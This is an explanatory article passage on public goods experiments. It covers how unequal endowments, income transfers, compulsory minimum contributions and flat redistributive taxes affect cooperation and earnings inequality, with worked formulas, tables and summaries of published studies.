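# Taxes and profit-sharing rules in public goods games: effects on cooperation and inequality

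## The public goods game and what unequal endowments do to it

A public goods game is an economic experiment in which members of a group can pay for something they will all enjoy. Each player receives some money and decides, usually in private, how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it among all the players, including any who put in nothing. The group earns most when everyone gives everything, but each player earns most by giving nothing and taking a share of what the others give. Sociologists and economists have used the game since the late 1970s to model voluntary effort in areas such as clean air, public health and teamwork.

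Members of real groups rarely start with equal means, and their organisations often move money between them. Governments tax and transfer incomes, clubs fine members who do not do their share, and partnerships divide profits by formula. Experimenters have added all these kinds of rules to the game. A rule can change both how much the group contributes and how its earnings are spread, and it may improve one while worsening the other. Judging a rule first requires knowing how unequal groups behave without one.

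### The linear game

In the standard version the fund is linear: one more unit of contributions always adds the same amount, however much is already there. A group has n players. Player i begins the round with an endowment e_i and contributes c_i, which can be anything from 0 to e_i. The contributions add up to C. The experimenter multiplies C by R and pays every player an equal part, so each player receives m = R/n for every unit that anyone contributes. Economists call m the marginal per capita return. Player i's earnings are

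π_i = e_i − c_i + mC

The game is a dilemma when m lies between 1/n and 1. A player who contributes one unit then gets back only m units, which is less than one, while the group as a whole gets back R = nm units, which is more than one.

Take four players with 20 units each and m = 0.4, which means that the experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6.

| What the players do | Player 1 earns | Each other player earns | Group earns |
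|---|---|---|---|
| All keep everything | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| All contribute everything | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Player 1 keeps everything, the others contribute everything | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| Player 1 contributes everything, the others keep everything | 8 | 28 | 92 |

If the others give everything, player 1 earns 44 by keeping and 32 by giving. If the others give nothing, she earns 20 by keeping and 8 by giving. Keeping earns her 12 more in both cases because she gets back only 0.4 of each unit she contributes. But all four players earn more when everyone gives (32 each) than when everyone keeps (20 each).

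In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If players care only about their own money, this game has one equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. Keeping everything is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. Free riding means contributing little or nothing while benefiting from what others contribute. Repeating the game a known number of times does not change the prediction. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so contributing in the round before it cannot encourage others to contribute later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

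### What players actually do

At first, people do not behave this way. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of the early experiments, describes a simple case in which four undergraduates each receive $5 and the experimenter doubles whatever they contribute. Contributions typically total 40 to 60 percent of the maximum. Some players give everything, some give nothing, and others give an amount in between. When the same players repeat the game, contributions fall. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collected final-round results for 1,042 participants in games without punishment and found that 73 percent gave nothing.

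The usual explanation for the decline is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do or when they expect others to. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) measured how each participant wanted to respond to others' contributions, then used that response and the participant's beliefs to predict what he or she would give in an ordinary game. They concluded that contributions decline because people are on average "imperfect" conditional cooperators, who only partly match what others give. For example, if everyone gives nine-tenths of the group's average from the previous round, an average contribution of 10 in the first round falls below 4 by the tenth, even if no one intends to free ride.

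Another motive matters more directly for rules that redistribute. Inequality aversion is a willingness to give up money to reduce differences between one's own earnings and those of others. In Fehr and Schmidt's version a player's satisfaction is

U_i = π_i − [λ_i/(n − 1)] Σ max(π_j − π_i, 0) − [γ_i/(n − 1)] Σ max(π_i − π_j, 0)

where the sums run over the other players j. The weight λ_i measures how much player i minds being behind, and γ_i how much he minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind hurts at least as much (γ_i ≤ λ_i) and that γ_i lies between 0 and 1. In a two-player group, someone with γ_i = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to the other.

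With equal endowments, a player for whom m + γ_i is below 1 still does best by giving nothing. If the group has more than m(n − 1)/2 such players, the only equilibrium is again for everyone to give nothing, because anyone who gave would end up with less than the free riders and resent it. With four players and m = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6, so one such player is enough. From bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt guessed that about 60 percent of people have a γ_i of 0.25 or less, which would leave roughly one group of four in forty without such a player. The theory therefore fits the collapse of contributions in the last round much better than the generous contributions at the start.

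If people are motivated by a dislike of unequal earnings, the rich should contribute a larger share of their endowments than the poor. When a player who is ahead of everybody contributes one unit, she loses 1 − m and reduces her lead over each of the others by one unit. She will want to contribute if γ_i exceeds 1 − m. A player who is behind everybody loses the same 1 − m by contributing and falls further behind.

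### Cooperation and equality are separate outcomes

Experimenters measure cooperation by the share of its endowments that a group contributes. They measure inequality by either the gap between the earnings of rich and poor players or the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference in earnings across all ordered pairs of players, including each player paired with themselves, divided by twice the mean earnings. It is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large group earns everything. In a group of four, its maximum is 0.75.

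The fund pays every player the same amount, so it drops out of any comparison between two of them:

π_i − π_j = (e_i − c_i) − (e_j − c_j)

The difference in the two players' earnings equals the difference in what they kept. The consequences are clearest in a group with two rich players holding 30 units each and two poor players holding 10 each, again with m = 0.4.

| Contributions | Total C | Each rich player earns | Each poor player earns | Gap | Gini |
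|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Everyone gives 5 | 20 | 33 | 13 | 20 | 0.22 |
| Only the poor give, and give everything | 20 | 38 | 8 | 30 | 0.33 |
| Everyone gives half | 40 | 31 | 21 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Everyone gives everything | 80 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

A total contribution of 20 can leave the earnings gap unchanged or widen it by half, depending on who contributes. The gap and the Gini can also change differently. When everyone gives 5, the gap stays at 20 but the Gini falls, because the gap is now a smaller share of larger earnings. Equal earnings also don't show whether players cooperated. If four players start with 20 units each, the Gini is 0 whether they all keep everything or all give everything and earn 32 each. An experiment that reports only cooperation or only inequality can therefore make a rule look better or worse than it is.

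### What happens when endowments are unequal

In older experiments, unequal endowments sometimes clearly lowered contributions, sometimes had no effect, and in a few cases raised them. The results differ partly because the games differed. In a non-linear game, each further unit adds less to the fund's value, and in a threshold game, the fund pays out only once contributions reach a set level. In these games, players who care only about money may contribute in equilibrium, and the distribution of endowments can affect how much. In a 1996 experiment, Chan and co-workers used a non-linear game in which more inequality should usually raise contributions, even among selfish players. Contributions did sometimes rise, though the rich gave less than the theory predicted and the poor gave more.

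Anderson, Mellor and Milyo, in *Inequality, Group Cohesion, and Public Good Provision*, tried to separate the effect of inequality from the effect of players having different amounts to give. They put 48 students into groups of eight for 30 rounds and gave everyone 10 tokens to allocate in each round. Only the fixed payment for taking part differed. In one block of ten rounds everyone received $7.50, and in another the payments ranged from $4 to $20 with the same average. When players knew only their own payment, inequality had no significant effect on contributions. When the experimenters handed out the payments in public and congratulated those with the larger ones, both the well-paid and the badly paid players contributed less. Six sessions are thin evidence, but they suggest that inequality reduces contributions only when players can see it.

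Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, have since pooled individual decisions from 24 published experiments, covering 7,650 participants in 2,064 groups and 118 treatments. All the experiments used linear games in groups of three or more. Groups with equal endowments contributed 58.6 percent of what they had, while groups with unequal endowments contributed 45.6 percent. However, the studies being compared differ in many ways besides inequality. After adjusting for factors such as group size, m and whether participants could punish, Suchon and Théroude estimate that the share contributed is about 4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the Gini coefficient of endowments.

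Most of the fall in contributions comes from richer players. Those with more than their group's median endowment gave 43.2 percent of their endowment. The others gave 55.3 percent, which is not significantly different from the share given in equal groups. In the adjusted model, the gap between richer players and the others grows with inequality.

| Gini of endowments | Poor players contribute | Rich players contribute |
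|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 56% | 53% |
| 0.125 | 55% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 41% |
| 0.45 | 51% | 31% |

The widening appears both when players earned their endowments in an earlier task and when chance decided them. Rich and poor alike gave smaller shares as inequality grew when endowments were earned, but only the rich did when endowments were due to chance. Suchon and Théroude describe the effect as causal. That seems fair for the comparison of rich with poor, because chance mostly decided who was rich within a group. It is more of a stretch for the effect of more inequality against less, because much of the variation in inequality lies between studies and participants were not randomly assigned to studies, a weakness that is hard to remove.

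Hariskos, Neitzel and Sääksvuori (2023) varied the degree of inequality in *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality*, which is not among the 24 studies. They put 192 participants, mostly students, into groups of four for 15 rounds with m = 0.4. In each group, the two who did best in a coding task became the rich players. Rich players received 25 units and poor players 15 under weak inequality, compared with 30 and 10 under strong inequality, so the group total was always 80. Two players contributed first, and the other two saw those contributions before making their own. The average contribution was 9.0 units under weak inequality and 5.1 under strong inequality. Rich players gave 10.2 units under weak inequality but 6.3 under strong inequality, although they had 5 more units to give.

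Poor players bore most of the cost. They earned between 20 and 23 units a round under weak inequality but only about 14 under strong inequality, while rich players earned about 29 and 32. Rich players started with 5 more units under strong inequality but earned only about 3 more, because the fund was smaller. The experiment had no treatment with equal endowments, so it can compare stronger inequality with weaker but cannot show the effect of having any inequality at all.

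Unequal endowments also lowered contributions outside the laboratory, in a public goods experiment that Markussen, Sharma, Singhal and colleagues (2021) ran with over 1,300 people across rural Vietnam (*Inequality, institutions and cooperation*).

### Why the rich hold back

The larger shares that inequality aversion would lead one to expect from the rich are the reverse of what Suchon and Théroude found. They propose instead that people care about their own money and about giving roughly the same share as others. If player i expects the others to give a share ŝ on average, and κ measures how much she minds departing from it, her best share is

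s_i = ŝ − (1 − m)e_i / 2κ

The second term is larger for the rich because giving the same share costs them more. With m = 0.4, giving half costs a player with 30 units a net 9, and a player with 10 units a net 3. More inequality then lowers the share the rich give and raises the share the poor give. If it also makes everyone expect less of the others, the rich give an even smaller share, while the two effects on the poor may cancel out. This roughly matches the data.

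However, the model does not easily explain one of Suchon and Théroude's own results. In the first round, they found no sign that the distance between rich and poor grows with inequality. If both groups start with the same expectations, the rich face the extra cost from their first decision, so the distance should already grow with inequality in that round. Something that develops over the rounds must therefore explain part of the effect.

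Disagreement about what is fair is a plausible explanation. Hariskos and colleagues asked 100 people who had not taken part what rich and poor players should give, and most answers were close to equal shares of endowment. Under weak inequality, players with money at stake tended to follow the standard that cost them less. Rich players who moved second tended to match the amount the first movers had given, while poor players tended to match the share. A conditional cooperator who thinks in shares will see a rich player who matches only the amount as shirking, and will give less in response. Under strong inequality, these patterns broke down and contributions varied widely.

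Rich players also have nothing to gain from full cooperation if their share of the endowment is too large. When the game has no known last round, players can sustain cooperation by giving only as long as the others do. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns m times the group's total endowment, but a player can always secure e_i by keeping it. Full cooperation can therefore last only if no player holds more than a fraction m of the total. In the group with endowments of 30, 30, 10 and 10, a rich player gets 32 from full cooperation, only 2 more than from no cooperation. If 5 units moved from each poor player to each rich one, a rich player would have 35 to keep but would still get only 32 from full cooperation. An interview in Nautilus' *How the Rich Imperil Cooperation* gives the extreme case of a player with 99 percent of the endowment, who has no incentive to cooperate with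 the owner of the remaining 1 percent.

### When the rich are also the more productive

In the games described so far, a unit adds the same amount to the fund whoever gives it. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, instead multiplied each player's contribution by a personal productivity factor. In their first linear experiment, 550 students at Beijing Normal University played in pairs for 20 to 25 rounds. The two players had either 24 units each or 36 and 12. In the "aligned" treatment the richer player was more productive, and in the "misaligned" treatment the poorer player was.

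Pairs contributed about 70 percent of their endowments when they were equal in every respect, when they differed only in productivity, and when inequality was aligned, meaning the richer player was also the more productive one. They contributed significantly less when only endowments differed, and least, about 55 percent, when inequality was misaligned, meaning the richer player was the less productive one. Lasting full cooperation is theoretically impossible only in the misaligned treatment, because the rich player's contributions are worth little and the partner has few units to offer in return. Both players gave everything in 43.5 percent of rounds under aligned inequality and in 18.3 percent under misaligned inequality. Aligned pairs also earned the largest surplus over their endowments, because the more productive player held more of the money. In every treatment with unequal endowments,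 the Gini of earnings was lower than the Gini of endowments, and it fell most under aligned inequality.

Cooperation is easier in pairs. With equal productivity m was 0.8, so a contributed unit cost its giver only 0.2, and each player knew whose contributions they were responding to. Contributions held steady or rose over the rounds instead of declining as they usually do. When Wang and colleagues ran the linear game with 312 students in groups of four, contributions were about the same under full equality, aligned inequality and misaligned inequality, so the drop to 55 percent is a result about pairs. The larger surplus under aligned inequality also appeared in groups of four, but not in threshold games, where unequal endowments of either kind lowered the group's earnings. The surplus under aligned inequality is a problem for redistribution, because taking money from a rich player who is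 also the more productive one can shrink what the group has to share.

### Where a rule can act

Ledyard's survey distinguishes an experiment's environment, which includes the endowments, from its institution, the rules for how players decide and get paid. A corrective rule can change either, and it can enter the earnings formula π_i = e_i − c_i + mC in four places.

A transfer from rich to poor before anyone decides changes the endowment e_i, and so what each player can give, but leaves the cost of giving a unit at 1 − m. A tax on earnings, π_i, applies after the players have contributed and the fund has paid out. Because it takes part of whatever a player kept, it can change the cost of giving as well as the gap between rich and poor. A levy can instead depend on how far a player's contribution, c_i, departs from what the others gave, so that low contributors pay and high contributors receive.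 This rule changes the incentive to give directly, but whether it narrows or widens the gap depends on who the low contributors are. Evidence from unequal groups shows that those who give the smallest share of their endowment are mostly the rich, but a poor player who gives half of 10 still contributes less than a rich player who gives a quarter of 30.

The last place is mC, the equal payment to everyone. Dividing the fund in proportion to contributions instead gives each player a private reason to contribute. The fund then no longer adds the same amount to everyone's earnings, and a player with three times the endowment can draw three times as much from it.

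## Income transfers and compulsory contributions

A lump-sum transfer is a payment or charge whose size does not depend on what the player contributes, such as moving money from rich players to poor ones before a round begins. Lump-sum transfers do not change the price of giving, which is the private income a player loses by contributing one more unit, after taxes and subsidies. A compulsory contribution also does not change this price for anything a player gives beyond the minimum, whereas a tax on what players keep would lower it.

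In the linear game, selfish players contribute nothing at this price however the money is divided, so these rules don't affect their voluntary contributions. Economists have therefore mostly studied transfers in a game where even selfish players contribute something.

### When selfish players contribute

In the linear game, the last unit a player keeps is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that each further unit kept is worth a little less than the one before, as it would be if people bought what they wanted most first. Private returns then diminish. For a player who keeps x_i = e_i − c_i, earnings might be

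π_i = 5x_i − 0.05x_i² + C

Keeping one more unit adds about 5 − 0.1x_i to the player's earnings, and contributing it adds 1 to everybody's. A selfish player keeps money until the two gains are equal, at x_i = 40, and contributes the rest.

Two players with 50 units each will therefore keep 40 and give 10. The fund holds 20 and each earns 140. They could do better, because a contributed unit is worth 2 to the pair. If both kept 30 and gave 20, each would earn 145. Players still free ride in this game, but they do it by giving too little rather than nothing.

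Now suppose the experimenter moves money from player 1 to player 2 before they decide.

| Transfer | Endowments | Contributions | Total C | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 10 and 10 | 20 | 140 and 140 |
| 5 | 45 and 55 | 5 and 15 | 20 | 140 and 140 |
| 10 | 40 and 60 | 0 and 20 | 20 | 140 and 140 |
| 15 | 35 and 65 | 0 and 25 | 25 | 138.75 and 145 |

After a transfer of 5 units from player 1 to player 2, both still want to keep 40, so player 1 contributes 5 less and player 2 contributes 5 more. Total contributions stay at 20 and nobody's earnings change. Economists use the term neutrality for the prediction that small income transfers among contributors leave the total provided unchanged.

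Warr (1983), in *The private provision of a public good is independent of the distribution of income*, proved that the result does not depend on a particular earnings formula or on players having the same preferences. In his model, the amount a contributor wants to keep depends on the size of the fund but not separately on her income. Call this amount h_i(C). What the players keep and what they contribute must add up to the total endowment E, so

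E − C = Σ h_i(C)

This equation determines C, and it includes the total endowment but not its division between the players. In the example, h_i is always 40, so 100 − C = 80 and C = 20 for any division that leaves both players with at least 40.

The proof requires that everyone affected by the transfer was already contributing, and that nobody loses more than they were giving. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that a larger transfer changes who contributes, and this changes the total. In the example, the limit is 10 units. A transfer of 15 leaves player 1 with 35, all of which she keeps. She cannot cut her gift below zero, so she absorbs the last 5 units of the loss herself. Player 2 contributes all 15 units he gained, and the total rises to 25.

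### What neutrality means for inequality

Where neutrality holds, an income transfer does not enlarge the fund or reduce inequality in well-being, because the recipient ends up no better off. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the theory, show that contributors with the same preferences end up equally well off, however unequal their incomes, because the richer ones contribute their extra income to the fund.

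Outside those limits, making endowments more equal can reduce provision of the public good. If the two players start with 35 and 65 units, equalising their endowments lowers the fund from 25 to 20. The poorer player gains 1.25 and the richer one loses 5, so together they earn less.

With three or more players, a transfer from poor to rich can benefit everyone, a result that Faias and colleagues credit to Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. For example, with endowments of 35, 35 and 80 and the same earnings formula, only the richest player contributes, and she gives 40. If each of the others gives her one unit, she contributes both. The two poorer players each lose 1.55 in private earnings but gain 2 from the larger fund. Neither would want to make the transfer alone, because giving one unit would reduce their private earnings by 1.55 and increase their return from the fund by only 1.

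This case for inequality depends on the rich player contributing every extra unit she receives. If she contributed only half, the fund would grow by 1 and the poorer players would be worse off.

### Do players undo a transfer?

Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger (2009), in *Income redistribution and public good provision*, tested neutrality with 128 students in Montpellier. Groups of four played ten rounds and then learned that they would play ten more. In one treatment, endowments changed between the two sequences from 20 units each to 15, 15, 25 and 25. In another, they changed from the unequal amounts to 20 each. Two control treatments kept the same endowments throughout, equal in one and unequal in the other.

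Players earned 41x_i − x_i² + 15C points, where x_i is the number of units a player kept and C is the group's total contribution. A selfish player should therefore keep 13 units whatever the endowment, and contribute 2 out of 15, 7 out of 20 or 12 out of 25. The predicted group total is 28 units in every treatment, but groups contributed more, averaging between 34 and 40 units depending on the treatment. Neither kind of redistribution changed the group total significantly. Individual players changed their contributions in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted.

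| Change in endowment | Predicted change in contribution | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 to 15 | −5 | −4.5 |
| From 20 to 25 | +5 | +2.5 |
| From 15 to 20 | +5 | +2.7 |
| From 25 to 20 | −5 | −3.7 |

In both treatments, players who lost money cut their contributions by more than the players who gained money raised theirs. These averages imply that group totals fell by about 4 units when endowments became unequal and by about 2 when they became equal. With only eight groups per treatment, the experiment could easily miss changes of that size, so its results are consistent with neutrality but not strong evidence for it. Maurice and colleagues first reported that the cuts were significantly larger than the increases when endowments became unequal, but the published version of *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* describes the difference as insignificant.

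One suggested explanation is that people start from what they gave before and adjust too little. Whatever the reason, the players who became richer passed on only about half of their gain, which counts against the idea that everyone benefits when the rich hold more.

The prediction of equal earnings also failed. Rich players gave roughly what the theory predicts for selfish players, while poor players gave significantly more. A poor player who gives 5 units instead of the predicted 2 earns 54 points less from what he keeps than a rich player who gives the predicted 12. Both receive the same payment from the fund, so the poor player earns less in total.

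Larger transfers may do more harm. Rouaix, Figuières and Willinger (2015) also used a game with diminishing private returns but began with a wider gap between rich and poor. In their experiment, equalising endowments lowered contributions.

### Equalising endowments in the linear game

Selfish players in the linear game contribute nothing with or without a transfer, so a transfer changes each player's earnings by exactly the amount given or received. Real players do contribute, but they contribute less when endowments are unequal. One might therefore expect removing the inequality to restore cooperation.

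*Does reducing inequality increase cooperation?* (Ramalingam and Stoddard, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, based on Robert Sugden's theory of reciprocity, in which people feel obliged to match what others give but not to exceed it. A poor player with 20 units cannot give more than 20, so a rich player feels obliged to give no more than 20. If everyone has 50, that limit rises to 50.

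They tested the idea in groups of four with m = 0.4, choosing the rich players at random. Each group played 20 rounds, then 20 more in which some groups had new endowments. In some groups the experimenters moved money from rich players to poor ones, while in others they gave the poor players extra money without taking any from the rich.

| Treatment | Endowments in rounds 1–20 | Endowments in rounds 21–40 | Group contribution, rounds 1–20 | Group contribution, rounds 21–40 |
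|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 107.7 | 77.8 |
| Always unequal | 20, 20, 80, 80 | 20, 20, 80, 80 | 52.8 | 44.5 |
| Equalised by transfer | 20, 20, 80, 80 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 49.0 | 44.1 |
| Extra money for one poor player | 20, 20, 80, 80 | 20, 80, 80, 80 | 46.8 | 46.6 |
| Some extra money for both | 20, 20, 80, 80 | 50, 50, 80, 80 | 49.0 | 65.8 |
| More extra money for both | 20, 20, 80, 80 | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 44.1 | 65.8 |

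The transfer did not raise contributions. The equalised groups gave about as much as the groups that stayed unequal, and much less than those that had been equal from the start. Players who had been rich gave about 21 percent of their endowment both before and after the transfer. Those who had been poor cut the share they gave from 40 to 24 percent. They still gave more units than before, but the former rich gave fewer.

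Giving extra money to both poor players raised contributions, but never above the level of the always-equal groups, which had less to give. Groups of four players with 80 units each contributed 21 percent of their money, compared with 39 percent in the always-equal groups. Players who had been rich throughout did not change their contributions when their partners received money, and the newly rich gave about as much as they did. This makes it unlikely that the transfer failed only because the rich resented losing money.

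The transfer was far more successful at reducing inequality. The average contributions imply that poor players earned about 32 units a round before the transfer and rich players about 83. Afterwards, the former poor earned about 56 and the former rich about 57.

### Why equalising endowments did not restore cooperation

In *Old habits die hard* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, Ramalingam and Stoddard argued that the experience of inequality locked groups into low cooperation. Another explanation is that the transfer did not change anyone's incentives, since each unit contributed still cost its giver 0.6.

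The equalised groups gave 44 units while the always-equal groups gave 78, even though both had the same endowments and faced the same cost of giving in the last 20 rounds. They differed only in their past, and because the experimenters assigned players at random, that past is the best explanation for the gap.

But players in the unequal groups may have remembered the low contributions of the previous 20 rounds rather than the inequality itself. A conditional cooperator who expects little from others will give little, whatever the reason for that expectation. Ramalingam and Stoddard could describe behaviour after the transfer quite accurately by assuming that players expected others to carry on as before. To separate the two explanations, one would need to compare the equalised groups with groups that had always been equal but had also contributed little in the first 20 rounds.

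In a further treatment, groups started equal and then became unequal, and their contributions fell to about the level of groups that had been unequal throughout. Past conditions therefore mattered much less when groups became unequal than when they became equal.

The transfer created no new incentive to give, which helps explain this asymmetry. In Sugden's theory, equal endowments make higher contributions possible, but giving nothing remains an equilibrium. For contributions to rise, someone has to give more first, lose 0.6 on each unit, and hope that the others follow. The most plausible account combines both explanations. Players had learned from low contributions to expect little, and because they still lost 0.6 on each unit they gave, they had no reason to act against that expectation. An experiment could test this by reducing that loss in some equalised groups and not in others.

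### Compulsory contributions

A group that wants a larger fund can also require everyone to pay into it. In the two-player example, suppose each player must contribute at least 5 units. Each wanted to give 10 anyway, so each gives the compulsory 5 and adds 5 more. The total is still 20 because the compulsory payment has crowded out an equal amount of voluntary giving.

Crowding out is the fall in voluntary contributions that follows compulsory ones or an outside rule. It can fully offset a compulsory contribution only if players were already giving at least that much voluntarily. A compulsory contribution of 15 each would raise the fund to 30 and each player's earnings from 140 to 143.75.

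In the linear game, selfish players contribute nothing voluntarily, so they have no contributions to cut when a compulsory one is introduced. For example, if four players have 20 units each, m = 0.4, and each must contribute 5, the fund grows by the full 20 units and everyone earns 23 instead of 20. The same rule has no effect in the other game, even though the players are equally selfish.

*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) used a game in which theory predicts complete crowding out. The 108 participants, all economics students, played 20 rounds in groups of three with 7 tokens each, changing groups every four rounds. In theory, selfish players would each give 3 tokens to a shared fund, although the group would earn most if everyone gave 6. In some sessions, 2 of each player's tokens went into the fund automatically, so selfish players would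 be expected to add only 1.

Players without the compulsory payment gave an average of 2.78 tokens, while those with it gave 3.35, including the 2 they had to give. The payment raised contributions by 0.57 tokens out of a possible 2, so crowding out was 71.5 percent. In the last round before each change of groups, when players had less reason to build a reputation with their partners, crowding out was 84 percent.

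Part of the increase may be mechanical, because the compulsory payment makes it impossible to give 0 or 1 tokens. Without it, players gave 0 or 1 about 16 percent of the time. Changing all of these choices to 2 would raise the average to 3.03, which would account for a little under half of the difference. It would not explain why players gave 4 or more tokens 39 percent of the time with the compulsory payment, compared with 26 percent without it. Andreoni also ran two versions that presented the compulsory payment differently, in case players were reacting to the layout of the earnings table, and the averages were 3.35 and 3.50.

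One explanation is that people enjoy giving. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990), Andreoni argued that people value their own gifts and not only the total, a motive he called "warm glow". A compulsory payment is then a poor substitute for a voluntary one, so people cut their gifts by less than they have to pay. With this motive, moving money to more generous people would also raise the total, so income transfers would not be neutral. Another possible explanation for the experiment's results is that generous players are more willing to give 4 or 5 when everyone must give 2, because they know that others cannot exploit them completely.

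Later experiments found more crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's design and found almost complete crowding out when the experimenters imposed the payment instead of letting players vote on it. Chan and colleagues (2002), in *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, used two levels of compulsory payment and mixed the groups every round. They could reject complete crowding out in only one of three comparisons, the one closest to Andreoni's design. Players in these games therefore offset most of a small compulsory payment, and sometimes nearly all of it. The estimates Andreoni cites for real charities and public radio are much lower, at 5 to 28 percent, perhaps because donors there care about the cause or feel social pressure to give.

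### Who has to pay the minimum

When endowments are unequal, the group must also decide how to divide the compulsory payment. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* (Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt, 2014) compared three ways to divide it in a linear game with m = 0.5. Groups of four had endowments of 10, 15, 15 and 20 and played 25 rounds. The compulsory payments always totaled 24 of the group's 60 units.

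| Minimum | Paid by players with 10, 15 and 20 | Group contribution, rounds 1–20 | Share of free money contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 36.4 | 61% |
| Same amount | 6, 6, 6 | 38.7 | 41% |
| Same share | 4, 6, 8 | 40.2 | 45% |
| Rising share | 2, 6, 10 | 44.7 | 58% |

If players were selfish, each minimum would raise the group's contribution from 0 to 24. But groups without a minimum voluntarily contributed 36.4, so a minimum could displace a lot of voluntary giving. By Andreoni's measure, crowding out was 90 percent when the minimum was the same amount for everyone, 84 percent when it was the same share of each player's endowment, and 65 percent when that share rose with the endowment.

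This measure is slightly too strict here, because groups had only 60 units and would have had to give 60.4 to show no crowding out. Keser and colleagues therefore also measured what fraction of their remaining money players gave after paying the minimum. When the minimum was a rising share, players gave almost as large a fraction as those without a minimum. When it was an equal amount for everyone, they gave much less, though this difference was only marginally significant.

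Only the rising share increased total contributions significantly compared with having no minimum. The evidence is modest because each treatment had ten groups and the groups without a minimum came from an earlier experiment. Contributions under the rising share started no higher than under the other minimums, but they grew over the first rounds and then held steady, which suggests that players were responding to one another as well as to the rule.

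Keser and colleagues think the compulsory minimum acted as a guide to what each player ought to give. Without a minimum, rich and poor players contributed about the same share of their endowments. When everyone had to pay 6 units, the poor gave larger shares than the rich, and when the required share rose with the endowment, the poorest players gave the smallest share. In every treatment, players tended to give similar shares of what they had left after the compulsory payment.

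Because of that habit, how the minimum is divided affects inequality even if it doesn't affect the total. If everyone gives half of what they have left, the group contributes 42 units under all three rules. The difference in earnings between the richest and poorest players, which equals the difference in what they keep, is 5 units when everyone pays the same amount, 3 when they pay the same share, and 1 when the share rises with the endowment. In the experiment, the Gini coefficient of earnings was also lowest when the share rose with the endowment.

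## A flat tax on earnings, returned in equal shares

A flat redistributive tax takes the same share t of every player's earnings and returns all the revenue in equal parts, so its budget balances. The tax narrows differences in earnings. It also reduces what a player loses by contributing, because a player who keeps a unit pays tax on it, and most of that tax goes to other players.

### The rate at which contributing pays

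Before tax, player i earns π_i = e_i − c_i + mC. If π̄ is the group's average earnings, her income after tax is

y_i = (1 − t)π_i + tπ̄

When she contributes one more unit, her own earnings before tax fall by 1 − m and those of every other player rise by m. The group as a whole gains nm − 1, so the average rises by m − 1/n. Her income after tax changes by

(1 − t)(m − 1) + t(m − 1/n) = m − 1 + t(n − 1)/n

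Without a tax, the change is m − 1, a loss. The tax adds t(n − 1)/n, which is the part of the tax on a kept unit that would have gone to the other players. Contributing pays only if this addition outweighs the loss:

t > (1 − m)n/(n − 1)

With four players and m = 0.4, the threshold is 80 percent. Suppose each player has 20 units and the other three contribute everything.

| Tax rate | Player 1 contributes everything and has | Player 1 keeps everything and has | Gain from free riding | Each contributor then has |
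|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 44 | 12 | 24 |
| 50% | 32 | 36.5 | 4.5 | 26.5 |
| 80% | 32 | 32 | 0 | 28 |
| 90% | 32 | 30.5 | −1.5 | 28.5 |

A 50 percent tax removes more than half of the gain from free riding, but selfish players still free ride. Whatever the others do, selfish players keep everything when the tax is 79 percent and contribute everything when it is 81 percent. In *Redistribution, Growth, and Inequality*, Cartwright, Horvath and colleagues (2026) likewise predict that selfish players will contribute nothing under a 50 percent tax in a game where wealth accumulates.

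Because m = R/n, the threshold also equals (n − R)/(n − 1). This is below 100 percent whenever R is above 1, so in any linear game where contributing helps the group, some tax short of full equalisation makes contributing profitable for the individual too. In large groups that tax may have to be very high. If R stays at 1.6, the threshold is 93 percent for ten players and over 99 percent for a hundred, because each player gets back a smaller share of what she contributes. If m instead stays at 0.4 however many people share the fund, as it might for clean air, the threshold falls towards 60 percent as the group grows.

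### Taxing all earnings or only kept money

The experimenter could tax only the money that players keep and leave their income from the fund alone. As long as the fund pays everyone the same amount, this makes no difference. Under a tax on all earnings, each player pays tmC on her income from the fund and receives the same tmC back when the experimenter returns the revenue. Both taxes leave her with

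y_i = (1 − t)(e_i − c_i) + t × (average amount kept) + mC

Written this way, the formula shows the price of giving. A player who contributes a unit gives up the 1 − t she would have kept after tax and the t/n she would have received back, so the price is 1 − t(n − 1)/n. In the group of four, it is 1 without a tax, 0.625 at 50 percent and 0.4 at 80 percent. A selfish player contributes when the price is below m.

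Under this formula, a player's net payment is t times the difference between what she keeps and what the group keeps on average. When endowments are equal, anyone who keeps more than average has contributed less than average, so the tax works like a charge on low contributors. When endowments are unequal, contributors can end up paying free riders. Suppose two players with 30 units each contribute half, and two with 10 units each contribute nothing. The rich players keep 15 and the poor ones 10, so at a 50 percent tax rate each rich player pays a net 1.25 units and each poor player receives 1.25.

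The effect on inequality needs no change in behaviour. The difference between any two players' incomes after tax is

y_i − y_j = (1 − t)(π_i − π_j)

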